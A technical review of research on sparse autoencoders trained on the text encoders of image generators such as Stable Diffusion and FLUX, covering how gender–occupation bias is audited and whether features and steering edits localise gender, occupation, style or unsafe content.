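# Sparse autoencoder features in the text encoders of image generators, and whether they localise gender and occupation

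## Text encoders, image generators and gendered occupations

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Systems such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX have two main parts. A text encoder, which is a language model, converts the prompt into a list of vectors. A denoiser then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those vectors, until an image remains. When a prompt names an occupation but not a gender, the people in the images still tend to be of one gender, such as women for nurses and men for mechanics.

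Every word of the prompt passes through the text encoder, so researchers have looked there for the association between gender and occupation. One tool they use is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned components, called features. If one feature stood for "female" and another for "nurse", a researcher could find, measure and change each one. It is still unsettled whether text encoders hold gender and occupation in single features, and the direct evidence comes from a handful of papers from 2025 and 2026.

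### From the prompt to the token states

Early versions of Stable Diffusion encode prompts with the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) describes how CLIP's tokeniser lower-cases the prompt, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's number in a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. The tokeniser also puts a start token before the prompt and an end-of-text token (EOS) after it, then adds padding tokens up to a fixed length of 77. If each word makes one token, the prompt "a photo of a person who works as a nurse" becomes one start token, ten word tokens, one EOS and 65 padding tokens.

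The encoder replaces each token number with a vector from a table and passes the 77 vectors through a stack of layers (twelve in CLIP). Each layer updates the vector at every position, and the updated vector is called the token state at that layer. In the CLIP model inside Stable Diffusion 1.x, a token state has 768 numbers. The denoiser receives the token states from the last layer or, in some generators, from the layer before it.

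Layers mix information between positions through attention. For each position, the layer computes a weight for each of the other positions and adds the weighted sum of their contents to the state. CLIP's text encoder uses a causal mask, which sets the weight of every later position to zero. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, explains the mask as a way to keep open the option of starting from a pretrained language model or adding word prediction as a training task.

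In the nurse prompt, "person" is at position 6 and "nurse" is at position 11, counting the start token as position 1. Because of the mask, the state at position 6 depends only on positions 1 to 6 at every layer. Replacing "nurse" with "mechanic" therefore leaves the state of "person" exactly the same, along with the states of "who", "works", "as" and the third "a". Only the states of the occupation word, the EOS token and the 65 padding tokens can contain information about the occupation. If the two prompts produce a woman and a man from the same starting noise, the difference must have entered through those 67 positions. At least with this word order, searching the state of "person" in CLIP cannot reveal occupational gender.

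### What the EOS and padding states hold

OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text encoders on 400 million pairs of images and texts, raising the similarity between matching pairs and lowering it between mismatched ones. In this comparison, only the top layer's EOS state represents the text. *ReFACT* (2023) points out that, because of the causal mask, EOS is also the only token of the original sequence that can draw on all the others. Its state works as a summary of the prompt. The word states had no training target of their own, but the denoiser takes all 77 states as input.

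Several experiments suggest that the EOS state, which summarises the prompt, strongly influences the image. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the EOS states between the two prompts in 3,000 pairs, and the images followed the transplanted EOS more than the words. *Padding Tone* (2025) blanked out everything except the EOS state. The average CLIP score, which measures the overall fit between image and text, was then 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt, and 0.30 in SDXL, compared with 0.34. These results make the EOS state an obvious place to look for gender information, but the CLIP scores do not establish that a person's apparent gender survives the blanking.

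The role of padding is more disputed. CLIP applies no padding mask, so the padding states pick up information from the prompt, as Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also pads by repeating the EOS token, which fills the prompt with near-copies of the summary. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested what each part contributes on 458 prompts for which this generator reproduces a training image. They scored how closely the altered output resembled the original one:

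| States set to zero | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|
| EOS only | 0.95 |
| All word states | 0.42 |
| All padding states | 0.07 |
| EOS and all padding states | 0.04 |

This evidence that the words hardly matter after encoding comes from memorised prompts, which are unusual. Yu and colleagues masked parts of ordinary prompts and found that the word states mattered more than the padding. *Padding Tone* found almost nothing in the padding produced by the encoders of Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of padding token, since Kim and No report that Stable Diffusion 2.1 no longer pads with EOS.

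In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) encoded phrases such as "blue apple", then replaced only the EOS and padding states with those from the phrase without the colour. The state of "apple" still carried the colour, but the generator drew an ordinary apple. The colour did survive in "red chair", a natural combination. "Male nurse" may behave like "blue apple", though Zhuang and colleagues did not test it. At a minimum, the result is a reason not to assume that editing one token state is enough to change the image.

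### Which generator uses which encoder

Findings about one encoder do not automatically carry over to the next generator, because the designs differ.

| Generator | Text encoders | What reaches the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | CLIP | one CLIP state per token |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP | one OpenCLIP state per token |
| SDXL | CLIP and a larger OpenCLIP | both states joined, 768 + 1,280 = 2,048 numbers per token |
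| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | two CLIP-type encoders and T5-XXL | states from all three |
| FLUX.1 | T5 and CLIP | one T5 state per token, plus a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt |

The FLUX.1 row is based on *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), an unofficial reconstruction from the public code, because the developer, Black Forest Labs, has published no technical description. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) gives the dimensions for SDXL, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes the combination in the 3.x series.

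T5 is a language model from Google. Its encoder has no causal mask, so each token's state can draw on the whole prompt. From the first layer on, the state of "person" in the nurse prompt can therefore contain information from "nurse", and the argument about the 67 positions fails for T5. T5 was trained only on text, so any link between nurses and women in its states comes from written language, whereas CLIP was trained on captions matched to pictures.

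T5 may matter little for a short occupation prompt in Stable Diffusion 3. The model's developers randomly switched off each text encoder 46.3% of the time during training so that it could also run with only some of them. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), human raters judged images made without T5 to be as good as those made with it in aesthetic quality (a 50% win rate), almost as good in following the prompt (46%), and clearly worse in rendering written text (38%). The two CLIP-type encoders probably provide nearly everything a plain prompt about a nurse needs.

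Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.1 and SDXL use a U-Net as the denoiser. This is a convolutional network with cross-attention layers, in which each patch of the image draws on the text encoder's token states. Those states stay fixed throughout denoising. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX instead use a transformer that processes text and image together, so the token states start as the encoder's output and change as the image forms. *Padding Tone* found that these transformers store visual information in padding positions that were nearly empty when they left the encoder.

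### How strongly gender follows occupation

Audits count the men and women that a generator draws when the prompt leaves gender open. One summary of these counts is the skew, which is the share of an occupation's images that show its more frequent gender, averaged over occupations. A skew of 50% means every occupation is split evenly between men and women, and 100% means each occupation appears as only one gender.

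Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. The face-analysis program DeepFace classified 76.4% of the images as male. Their stereotype score is the distance from an even split, so adding 50 gives the skew. It was 78.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 81.5% for 2.1, 82.5% for SDXL and 79.1% for 3 Medium, with no steady improvement from one version to the next.

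Some of these numbers look wrong for individual occupations. DeepFace labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) sorted 15,000 images from six open generators, including SDXL, by hand and found no male nurses. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model as the labeller and counted 99% of SDXL's nurses as women. Prompt wording is unlikely to explain the gap, because both the DeepFace audit and the one by Kolli and colleagues included "a photo of a nurse". Gupta and Brown ran SDXL at 512 × 512 pixels, half its native resolution in each direction, which may have degraded the faces. They also checked DeepFace against a human reviewer, who agreed on 48 of 50 images, but a random sample of 50 from 20 occupations would contain only two or three nurses on average. DeepFace probably mistook many women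 for men, which would make the overall male share too high and the skew for occupations like nursing too low.

For some occupations, the association is also hard to change. Kolli and colleagues generated 66,240 images of 92 occupations in fitting and unfitting scenes, and the share of female nurses moved by at most five percentage points in any of four generators. Mechanics were male in 94% to 100% of images. The association is easier to change for other occupations. In the images that Vandewiele and colleagues sorted, 92% to 100% of surgeons were male for five generators, but only 23% were male in images from FLUX.1. Asking FLUX.1 for a "corporate" portrait of a surgeon raised the male share to 67%, and asking for a "beautiful" one lowered it to 5%. Neither word names a gender, so words other than the occupation's name also affect the gender shown.

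All these labels record how a figure looks to an annotator or a program, since a generated figure has no gender identity to ask about. The labels nearly always use two categories, so "gender" in this literature means apparent, binary gender, and the counts omit people who present as neither a man nor a woman. An audit also records only the finished image, so it cannot show whether the text encoder supplies the gender or the denoiser adds it to a text vector that encodes only the occupation. Separating the two requires experiments inside the generator.

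### From neurons to features, and three tests

Many of an encoder's neurons, the individual numbers that its layers compute, are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The simplest way to study an encoder, which is to find what makes each neuron's value rise, therefore seldom works well. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction that spans many neurons.

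As a toy example, suppose a state consists of two neuron values and must represent three concepts, "nurse", "snow" and "guitar". The network can space them evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A value of −0.5 on the first neuron then fits snow and guitar equally well, and the second neuron responds to both with opposite signs, so neither neuron has a clean meaning. But if only one concept is present at a time, the two values together identify it. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover such directions from real token states, on the assumption that only a few concepts are active in each state.

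To say that a feature localises a concept is to make three claims, and each needs its own test.

Detection concerns whether the feature fires when the concept is present and only then, so its precision and recall should both be close to 100%. For "nurse", this is easy to check against the prompt. Gender is harder to check because a neutral nurse prompt contains no gender word. If a "female" feature fires on such a prompt, the activation may be an error or may reflect the association under study, and the experimenter has to decide in advance which to count it as.

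Concentration is tested by removing the feature and measuring how much gender information remains. If *x* is a token state, *z* the feature's value and *d* its direction, then *x* − *z·d* is the state with the feature removed. A new linear probe, which is a simple classifier, can be trained on these altered states to predict gender. If accuracy falls from 98% to 50% on a balanced set of men and women, the feature held nearly all the gender information that a linear method can read. If it falls only to 95%, most of that information is elsewhere in the state, so a feature can detect gender and still fail the concentration test. The other token positions also matter, because removing the feature from the state of "nurse" does not change the EOS state.

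A feature gives selective control if changing its value changes the intended concept in the image and little else. Changing a gender feature, for example, should change a nurse's apparent gender but keep the occupation and the room the same. Judging this requires a baseline, because generators tie gender to much besides the face. *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) changed only the gender word in the prompt and kept the starting noise the same. Across four generators, the men more often did the work while the women posed, and the women looked younger in 79 of 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average. The fairest baseline for a gender feature is the word "woman" itself, and a feature that also made the nurse younger would be no less selective than that word.

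## How a sparse autoencoder decomposes token states

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns a token state into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the state from that list. Researchers train both on many token states while keeping the text encoder's weights fixed. The training uses no labels, such as whether a state came from a prompt about a woman or about a nurse. Most SAE work on text encoders follows a recipe that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues developed on OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4 and described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

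### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let *x* be a token state and *N* the number of features. In the form that Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, use for image generators, the SAE computes a code *z* with *N* entries and a rebuilt state *x̂*:

*z* = TopK(ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*))

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

The calculation runs as follows.

1. Subtract *b*, the pre-encoder bias. This learned vector plays the part of a typical state, so the features only have to describe how *x* departs from it.
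2. Multiply by the encoder matrix *E*, which has one row per feature. The result for each feature is large when *x* − *b* points the same way as its row. Then add *c*, the encoder bias, which makes each feature easier or harder to activate.
3. Apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.
4. Apply TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero.
5. Multiply by the decoder matrix *D*, which has one column per feature, and add *b* back.

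Column *i* of *D* is the direction *dᵢ* of feature *i*, so the rebuilt state is *b* + *z₁d₁* + … + *z_N d_N*, where at most *k* of the feature values *zᵢ* are nonzero. Kim and Ghadiyaram rescale every column to length 1 after each training step, so that a feature's value alone gives the size of its contribution. The expansion factor is *N* divided by the number of entries in the state. It is 4 for 3,072 features and a Stable Diffusion 1.x state, which has 768 entries.

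Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this loss small:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*e* − *ê*‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. The second term, the auxiliary loss, trains features that have stopped firing. A feature that never makes the top *k* has no effect on *x̂*, so the first term cannot train it. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they found up to 90% of features dead. The auxiliary loss takes the *k*_aux dead features with the highest values and builds a vector *ê* from them alone. It then measures the difference between *ê* and the leftover *e* = *x* − *x̂*, so the dead features learn to reconstruct what the active ones did not. The weight *α* is usually 1/32 and *k*_aux usually 256. When Gao and colleagues used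 this term and also initialised *E* as the transpose of *D*, only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead.

Earlier SAEs had no TopK step. Their loss instead penalised the sum of the values in *z*, which shrinks all of them towards zero, including the useful ones. TopK avoids this shrinkage and sets the number of active features directly.

### A toy example

In a hypothetical example, a token state has three numbers, which track occupation, gender and setting, in that order. The autoencoder has six features (an expansion factor of 2), with *k* = 2, *b* = (1, 1, 1) and *c* = 0, and each row of *E* equals the matching column of *D*. A prompt about a female nurse outdoors gives *x* = (4, 5, 2), so *x* − *b* = (3, 4, 1).

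| Feature | Direction | Value before ReLU | Value in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| mechanic | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| female | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| male | (0, −1, 0) | −4 | 0 |
| outdoors | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| indoors | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The rebuilt state is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 1) = (4, 5, 1). The leftover *e* is (0, 0, 1), and the reconstruction error is 1. "Outdoors" had a positive value but ranked third, so the SAE dropped the setting. If the feature ranked third in every training prompt, it would be dead.

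The loss does not favour this dictionary for having features that match the words a person would use. A second dictionary could keep the two setting features but replace the other four with directions that mix occupation and gender: "female nurse" at (0.6, 0.8, 0), its opposite "male mechanic" at (−0.6, −0.8, 0), and the pair (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). For the female nurse outdoors, "female nurse" has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and "outdoors" has the value 1. These two features rebuild the state exactly, with the other four at zero.

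| Prompt | *x* − *b* | Error, separate features | Error, mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| female nurse outdoors | (3, 4, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| male nurse outdoors | (3, −4, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| nurse outdoors, gender unstated | (3, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The mixed dictionary has the lower loss if the training text contains more female nurses than nurses of unstated gender, and the separate dictionary does if it contains fewer. At equal numbers the two tie, and the random starting values could decide between them. The mixed dictionary also describes the male nurse oddly. The strongest feature in that description is the unnamed direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), with a value of 4.8, and "male mechanic" fires at 1.4 although the prompt mentions no mechanic.

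### What the objective rewards

Training favours any set of directions that rebuilds the training states with small error and few active features. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) states that the reconstruction loss "decides what its dictionary represents". A human concept gets its own feature only if that lowers the error. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many features and *k* = 1 could give every possible state its own feature, which would rebuild every state perfectly but reveal no structure.

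The features an SAE learns for sparse reconstruction partly match human concepts. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and measured how well the best single feature predicted the answers to each. The scores improved during training, although training did not use the answers. They also report that many features, especially those from GPT-4, still activated in contexts that did not share a single meaning. Both results come from language models, so they are indirect evidence about the text encoders of image generators.

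Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) give a rougher indication for those encoders in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They kept only the features that fired on nouns, adjectives and adverbs in a set of image captions, which left about 10% of the features. The rest may still be meaningful, since a feature for a preposition or a comma would fail this filter. But when they trained an SAE on the combined output of Stable Diffusion 3.5's three text encoders, many of the activations had no clear meaning.

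The loss also weights every direction in the state equally, so an error of one unit along a gender direction adds as much to the loss as an error of one unit along a direction that doesn't affect the denoiser. Gao and colleagues measured how much reconstruction errors can matter by replacing GPT-4's internal states with the versions rebuilt by their 16-million-feature SAE. By a common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the states to zero, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. Yet with the rebuilt states, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. If gender takes up a small part of a token state, an SAE could have a low overall error and still miss some of the gender information.

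### The choices made for text encoders

Five teams have trained SAEs, for different purposes, on the text encoders of image generators. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, study gender and occupation directly. Kim and Ghadiyaram mainly remove nudity and violence and change photographic styles. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, remove celebrities, artists' styles and nudity. Olson and colleagues look for attributes that steering can add, such as "elderly" or "sunglasses". Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, edit one person in an image, for example by adding a smile.

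| Study and generator | Layer | Token states | Training text | *k* | Features (expansion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.x | next to last | EOS only | 257,478 biographies | 32 | 24,576 (32×) |
| Wu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.x | next to last | EOS only | same biographies | 32 | (48×) |
| Wu and colleagues, SDXL, larger encoder only | next to last | EOS only | same biographies | 64 | 81,920 (64×) |
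| Kim and Ghadiyaram, Stable Diffusion 1.4, unsafe content | 10th of 12 | every token | 4,703 user prompts likely to give unsafe images | 32 | 3,072 (4×) |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram, Stable Diffusion 1.4, styles | 11th of 12 | every token | about 4,000 ChatGPT prompts on 40 styles | 64 | 49,152 (64×) |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram, FLUX.1-dev | 23rd of 24 in T5 | every token | the same 4,703 user prompts | 64 | 65,536 (16×) |
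| Tian and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4, celebrities and styles | block 8, numbered from 0 to 11 | every token | 57,000 texts: 400 names in templates, plus captions | 64 | 524,288 (683×) |
| Olson and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | next to last | every token | a large corpus of prompts | not in main text | not in main text |
| Kamenetsky and colleagues, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 | final T5 output | every token except padding | 12 million captions and prompts | 300 | 65,536 (16×) |

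The layer affects what a state contains and how far an edit can spread. If a researcher changes the state of "nurse" at block 8 of CLIP, the remaining layers can carry the change to the EOS and padding states. A change to the encoder's final output stays at the edited position. Kamenetsky and colleagues chose the final output because the denoiser receives those vectors. This suits their aim of editing one person, but it cannot be used to trace how the information reached that token.

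Kim and Ghadiyaram compared layers by how often unsafe content remained after steering. Violence remained in about 44% of images when they steered at the 10th or 12th layer, and in 82% to 85% at the 4th, 6th or 8th. They suggest that later layers represent more abstract meaning. However, an edit at an early layer passes through more layers afterwards, which may weaken it, so poor steering there does not prove that the concept was absent. Tian and colleagues found less difference between layers when they used the SAE to detect prompts about concepts to be erased. Whichever layer they used, it correctly recognised at least 96% of prompts that were not about those concepts.

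A dictionary trained only on end-of-sequence (EOS) states describes whole prompts. In "the nurse finished her shift", CLIP's causal mask allows the EOS state to combine "nurse" with the later "her", but the state of "nurse" cannot include "her". An EOS dictionary can therefore have a feature for texts about female nurses without having separate features for "nurse" and "her". A dictionary trained on every token is also trained on the state of "nurse", so it is more likely to have a feature for that word. The difference is smaller in T5, where each state can draw on the whole prompt.

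Wu and colleagues train the SAE on EOS states but apply the gender correction to the state of the occupation word, to keep the edit local. Because the SAE was not trained on word states, a direction that separates men from women in EOS states may not do so in the state of "nurse".

If training used all 77 positions of a prompt as short as "a photo of a person who works as a nurse", 84% of the samples from that prompt would be padding states, and the loss would reward features that reconstruct them. Kamenetsky and colleagues exclude padding states. Tian and colleagues report about 1,000 training states from each batch of 50 prompts, or about 20 per prompt, so they apparently left out most or all of the padding too.

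An SAE has features only for what varies in its training text. If every prompt in the toy example were about a nurse, the first number would always be 4. The pre-encoder bias would then become 4 in that position, and the SAE could rebuild the number without a "nurse" feature. Similarly, if every prompt were about a woman, the SAE would not need a gender feature.

The biographies that Wu and colleagues use cover 28 occupations and keep the names and pronouns that indicate gender. But they describe the set as highly imbalanced, with some occupations dominated by one gender. The toy example suggests that an SAE can use mixed features on such text with little increase in loss, because gender and occupation often occur in the same combinations and few texts leave gender open. CLIP also accepts only 75 tokens between the start token and EOS, so the SAE never receives the end of a longer biography.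 An audit prompt such as "a photo of a person who works as a nurse" differs from a biography in length and wording.

Kim and Ghadiyaram chose user prompts for their unsafe content, but the prompts also mention seasons and camera framing. With an SAE trained on these prompts, they could give a scene a wintry look or turn a close-up of a dog into a full shot. They did not test whether the prompts mention enough ordinary occupations to produce occupation features. The 12 million texts of Kamenetsky and colleagues are a more promising source of features about people, since 10 million of them are captions focused on humans.

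A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary, or set of features, can represent finer distinctions. Tian and colleagues varied the dictionary size from 32,768 to 524,288 features and found that features in smaller dictionaries fired on more tokens and were worse at distinguishing the concepts to be erased from other concepts. Fine distinctions help when the aim is to remove one celebrity and keep another. But a large dictionary may make it harder to find gender in one place, because it has room for many specific features that each cover only some women.

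The amount of training text per feature also differs greatly. Each state activates *k* features, so in one pass through the training text an average feature fires about 140 times in Tian and colleagues' SAE, 335 times in Wu and colleagues' smallest SAE, and 3.7 million times in Kamenetsky and colleagues' SAE. Many of Tian and colleagues' states are also duplicates, because the causal mask gives the words before the name in "A portrait of Adam Driver" the same states whichever celebrity follows. With so few examples, a feature may become tied to particular names or sentences.

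Kim and Ghadiyaram found that dictionary size hardly mattered for removing nudity. Nudity remained in 0.36% of images with 3,072 features and in 0.47% to 0.53% with larger dictionaries, compared with 17.8% without steering. They chose the dictionary size partly from results like these, which give no reason to expect the smallest dictionary to be best for isolating gender.

A fixed *k* gives every token the same number of active features, which Gao and colleagues consider suboptimal. The word "a" probably needs fewer features than "nurse", but both get 32. Kamenetsky and colleagues describe a variant, BatchTopK, that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens so that some can use more features than others. They also describe a nested loss, for which the autoencoder rebuilds each state several times, using a longer initial stretch of the dictionary each time. The earliest features must therefore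 help rebuild the state without the later ones, which favours broad features at the start. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) applies a nested loss to encoders such as CLIP, outside image generation, and also trains without labels for social attributes.

### Steering without the top-k step

After training, Kim and Ghadiyaram remove the TopK step before steering, as do Wu and colleagues. Both teams say they do this because the step discards small values that may matter for image quality and for changing the concept. ReLU still sets negative values to zero, but nothing limits how many positive values remain. In Kim and Ghadiyaram's smaller SAE, up to 3,072 features can then be active instead of the 32 that TopK allows, so the code is no longer sparse in the sense for which the SAE was trained.

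The extra values can also make the reconstruction worse. For example, a small dictionary with *k* = 1 could have three overlapping features: "nurse" at (1, 0, 0), "female" at (0, 1, 0) and "female nurse" at (0.6, 0.8, 0). For a female nurse with *x* − *b* = (3, 4, 0), their values are 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps only "female nurse", and 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives exactly (3, 4, 0). Without TopK, all three features contribute and the result is (6, 8, 0), twice the correct value. The main loss never corrected the two extra values because TopK always removed them during training.

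Gao and colleagues found the same problem in real SAEs. When they kept more features at test time than in training, the error fell slightly at first and then rose substantially. They prevented this by training with two limits at once, *k* and 4*k*, but Kim and Ghadiyaram train with a single *k*, as do Wu and colleagues.

Kim and Ghadiyaram and Wu and colleagues avoid part of the damage by adding to the prompt's original token state instead of replacing it, so any part the SAE cannot rebuild stays in place. Kim and Ghadiyaram encode a separate text that names the concept, such as "minimalist", multiply its code by a chosen strength and add the decoded result. Wu and colleagues add a decoded gender direction. Kamenetsky and colleagues and Tian and colleagues instead pass the state itself through the SAE, which loses the part it cannot rebuild. Tian and colleagues limit the loss by using the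 rebuilt state only when the SAE indicates that the prompt contains a concept to be erased.

Removing TopK may well improve the images, but it makes a successful edit weaker evidence of localisation. If thousands of small values contribute to the added vector, the edit shows only that the vector as a whole changes the image. To show that a few features are responsible, a researcher would have to repeat the edit with only those features active and compare the results.

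## Matching features to concepts and testing the match by steering

A trained SAE has thousands of numbered but unnamed features. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes two ways to name them. A researcher can start from a concept, such as "female", and search for the features that represent it, or start from a feature and work out which concept it matches. Kim and Ghadiyaram, Tian and colleagues, and Kamenetsky and colleagues start from a concept, whereas Olson and colleagues start from features. All four teams then check the match by steering, which means altering a prompt's token states and looking at how the image changes.

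Steering experiments differ in what they alter, which can be one feature, a chosen set of features, or a dense vector to which thousands of features contribute.

### Adding the whole code of a phrase

Kim and Ghadiyaram let the user describe the concept in words.

1. Run a phrase such as "minimalist" through the text encoder to get its token states *x_C*.
2. Encode these states with the SAE, leaving out the TopK step, to get the code *z_C*.
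3. Multiply the code by a strength *λ*, decode it and add the result to the prompt's token states *x*:

*x*_steered = *x* + *D*(*λz_C*)

A positive *λ* adds the concept and a negative one subtracts it. Every feature that fires on the phrase contributes, so the result is a dense vector and the images cannot be used to test any single feature.

The addition runs position by position. If "minimalist" is one token, it sits at position 2, its EOS token sits at position 3, and padding fills the remaining 74 positions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads with EOS, so nearly every position of the prompt receives something close to a summary of the phrase. In "a photo of a person who works as a nurse", "nurse" is at position 11 and would receive one of the phrase's padding vectors, so the edit does not target the word that the concept describes.

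The evidence for style consists of example images. Steering with the phrase "minimalist" made Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a landscape more plainly as *λ* rose towards 1 and more elaborately as it fell towards −1. In SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, steering with "winter" removed the leaves from a tree next to a bench, and steering with "a blue car" turned a car blue. Strong steering sometimes also changed other things, such as the style of the bench.

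Kim and Ghadiyaram tested the removal of nudity on the same user prompts they had used to train the SAE. At *λ* = −0.5, the number of images with nudity fell from about 837 to 17, and a much weaker edit, at *λ* = −0.1, reduced it to about 122. They also applied the nudity edit to 10,000 ordinary captions, where it should ideally do nothing, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.3 to 30.8. When 22 people compared 50 harmless images with their steered versions, they preferred the steered one 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9% of the time.

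The phrase for nudity was a list of nine terms. Two name male anatomy and none names female anatomy, so subtracting the code may also subtract features associated with men. Kim and Ghadiyaram's measures would not reveal this, because they do not include the gender of the people in the images.

Steering removed both nudity and violence most effectively at the 10th of CLIP's 12 layers. At the 8th layer, it did almost as well for nudity, which remained in 0.45% of images, compared with 1.02% at the 12th. But steering at the 8th layer left violence in most images. A layer that works well for one concept can therefore work poorly for another, so gender would need its own comparison.

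The size of the dictionary hardly mattered for removing nudity, which is unsurprising because the method adds up the whole code. A larger dictionary may split a concept among more features, but the sum still includes all of them.

A little algebra shows how small a part the individual features play. If the SAE rebuilt the phrase's states perfectly, then *Dz_C* would equal *x_C* − *b*, where *b* is the pre-encoder bias. Steering would then amount to this:

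*x*_steered = *x* + *λ*(*x_C* − *b*)

The formula is now just the phrase's own token states minus a typical state, which anyone could compute without training an SAE. Kim and Ghadiyaram tried this version and two similar ones, and their example images show incomplete removal or poorer quality. They conclude that the SAE's nonlinear steps are necessary. However, they give no counts for this comparison, and without TopK the decoded vector may be longer than *x_C* − *b*, so the same *λ* can steer more strongly. A fair comparison would first match the vectors' lengths.

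A later experiment suggests that the dense vector also affects neighbouring concepts. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) used seven methods, including Kim and Ghadiyaram's, to remove eight celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They scored each method by how much it changed the target minus how much it changed four similar celebrities and nine generic prompts. Kim and Ghadiyaram's method came second when the change was measured with CLIP (0.279, compared with 0.296 for Shivam and colleagues' own method), but last when it was measured with a face-recognition network (−0.077, compared with 0.636). The negative score means it altered other people's faces more than the target's. Shivam and colleagues had set the strength of the rival steering methods to maximise the CLIP score, which may have disadvantaged them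 on faces. Even so, a method can remove a concept and preserve general image quality without separating one person from another.

### Discarding features that other concepts share

Tian and colleagues do select features, and their rule has two steps. For a concept *C*, they first take each feature's highest value over the concept's tokens, so that "Bill Clinton" gets one value per feature rather than two. They keep the features with the highest values as the set *F_C*. They then discard every feature that also belongs to the set of a concept they want to preserve:

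*F̂*_target = *F*_target \ (*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ …)

The sets *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on come from the preserved concepts. For celebrities, these were 100 other celebrities and 1,000 ordinary captions. The selected features are strong for the target and not among the strongest for any preserved concept. A selected feature can still fire weakly on a preserved concept such as "person", because only the strongest features enter that concept's set.

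Tian and colleagues erase the concept by multiplying the values of the selected features by a negative number and decoding the altered code. They apply the edit only if the difference between the original state and the SAE's output indicates that the prompt contains a target.

In one test, Tian and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once. A celebrity detector recognised over 99% of them in images from the unmodified generator and none after the edit. It still recognised 89.1% of the 100 celebrities to be preserved, the same share as before. The strongest competing method, CPE, which trains an extra module for each concept, left 0.4% of the targets recognisable and preserved 88.3% of the others. Tian and colleagues had used the 100 preserved celebrities both to train the SAE and to select the features, but the results also held on 10,000 user prompts used for neither, where the average CLIP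 score was 32.06, compared with 32.17 for the unmodified generator.

The gate accounts for much of the method's preservation of other concepts. When it stays closed, the generator receives the original token state and produces the original image, however crude the edit would have been. Tian and colleagues reported zero distance between the preserved celebrities' images before and after the intervention, which is consistent with a gate that almost never opened for them. These results show that the SAE can distinguish a prompt about Adam Driver from one about Keanu Reeves. Tian and colleagues would have to leave the gate open for every prompt to test whether the selected features affect only Adam Driver.

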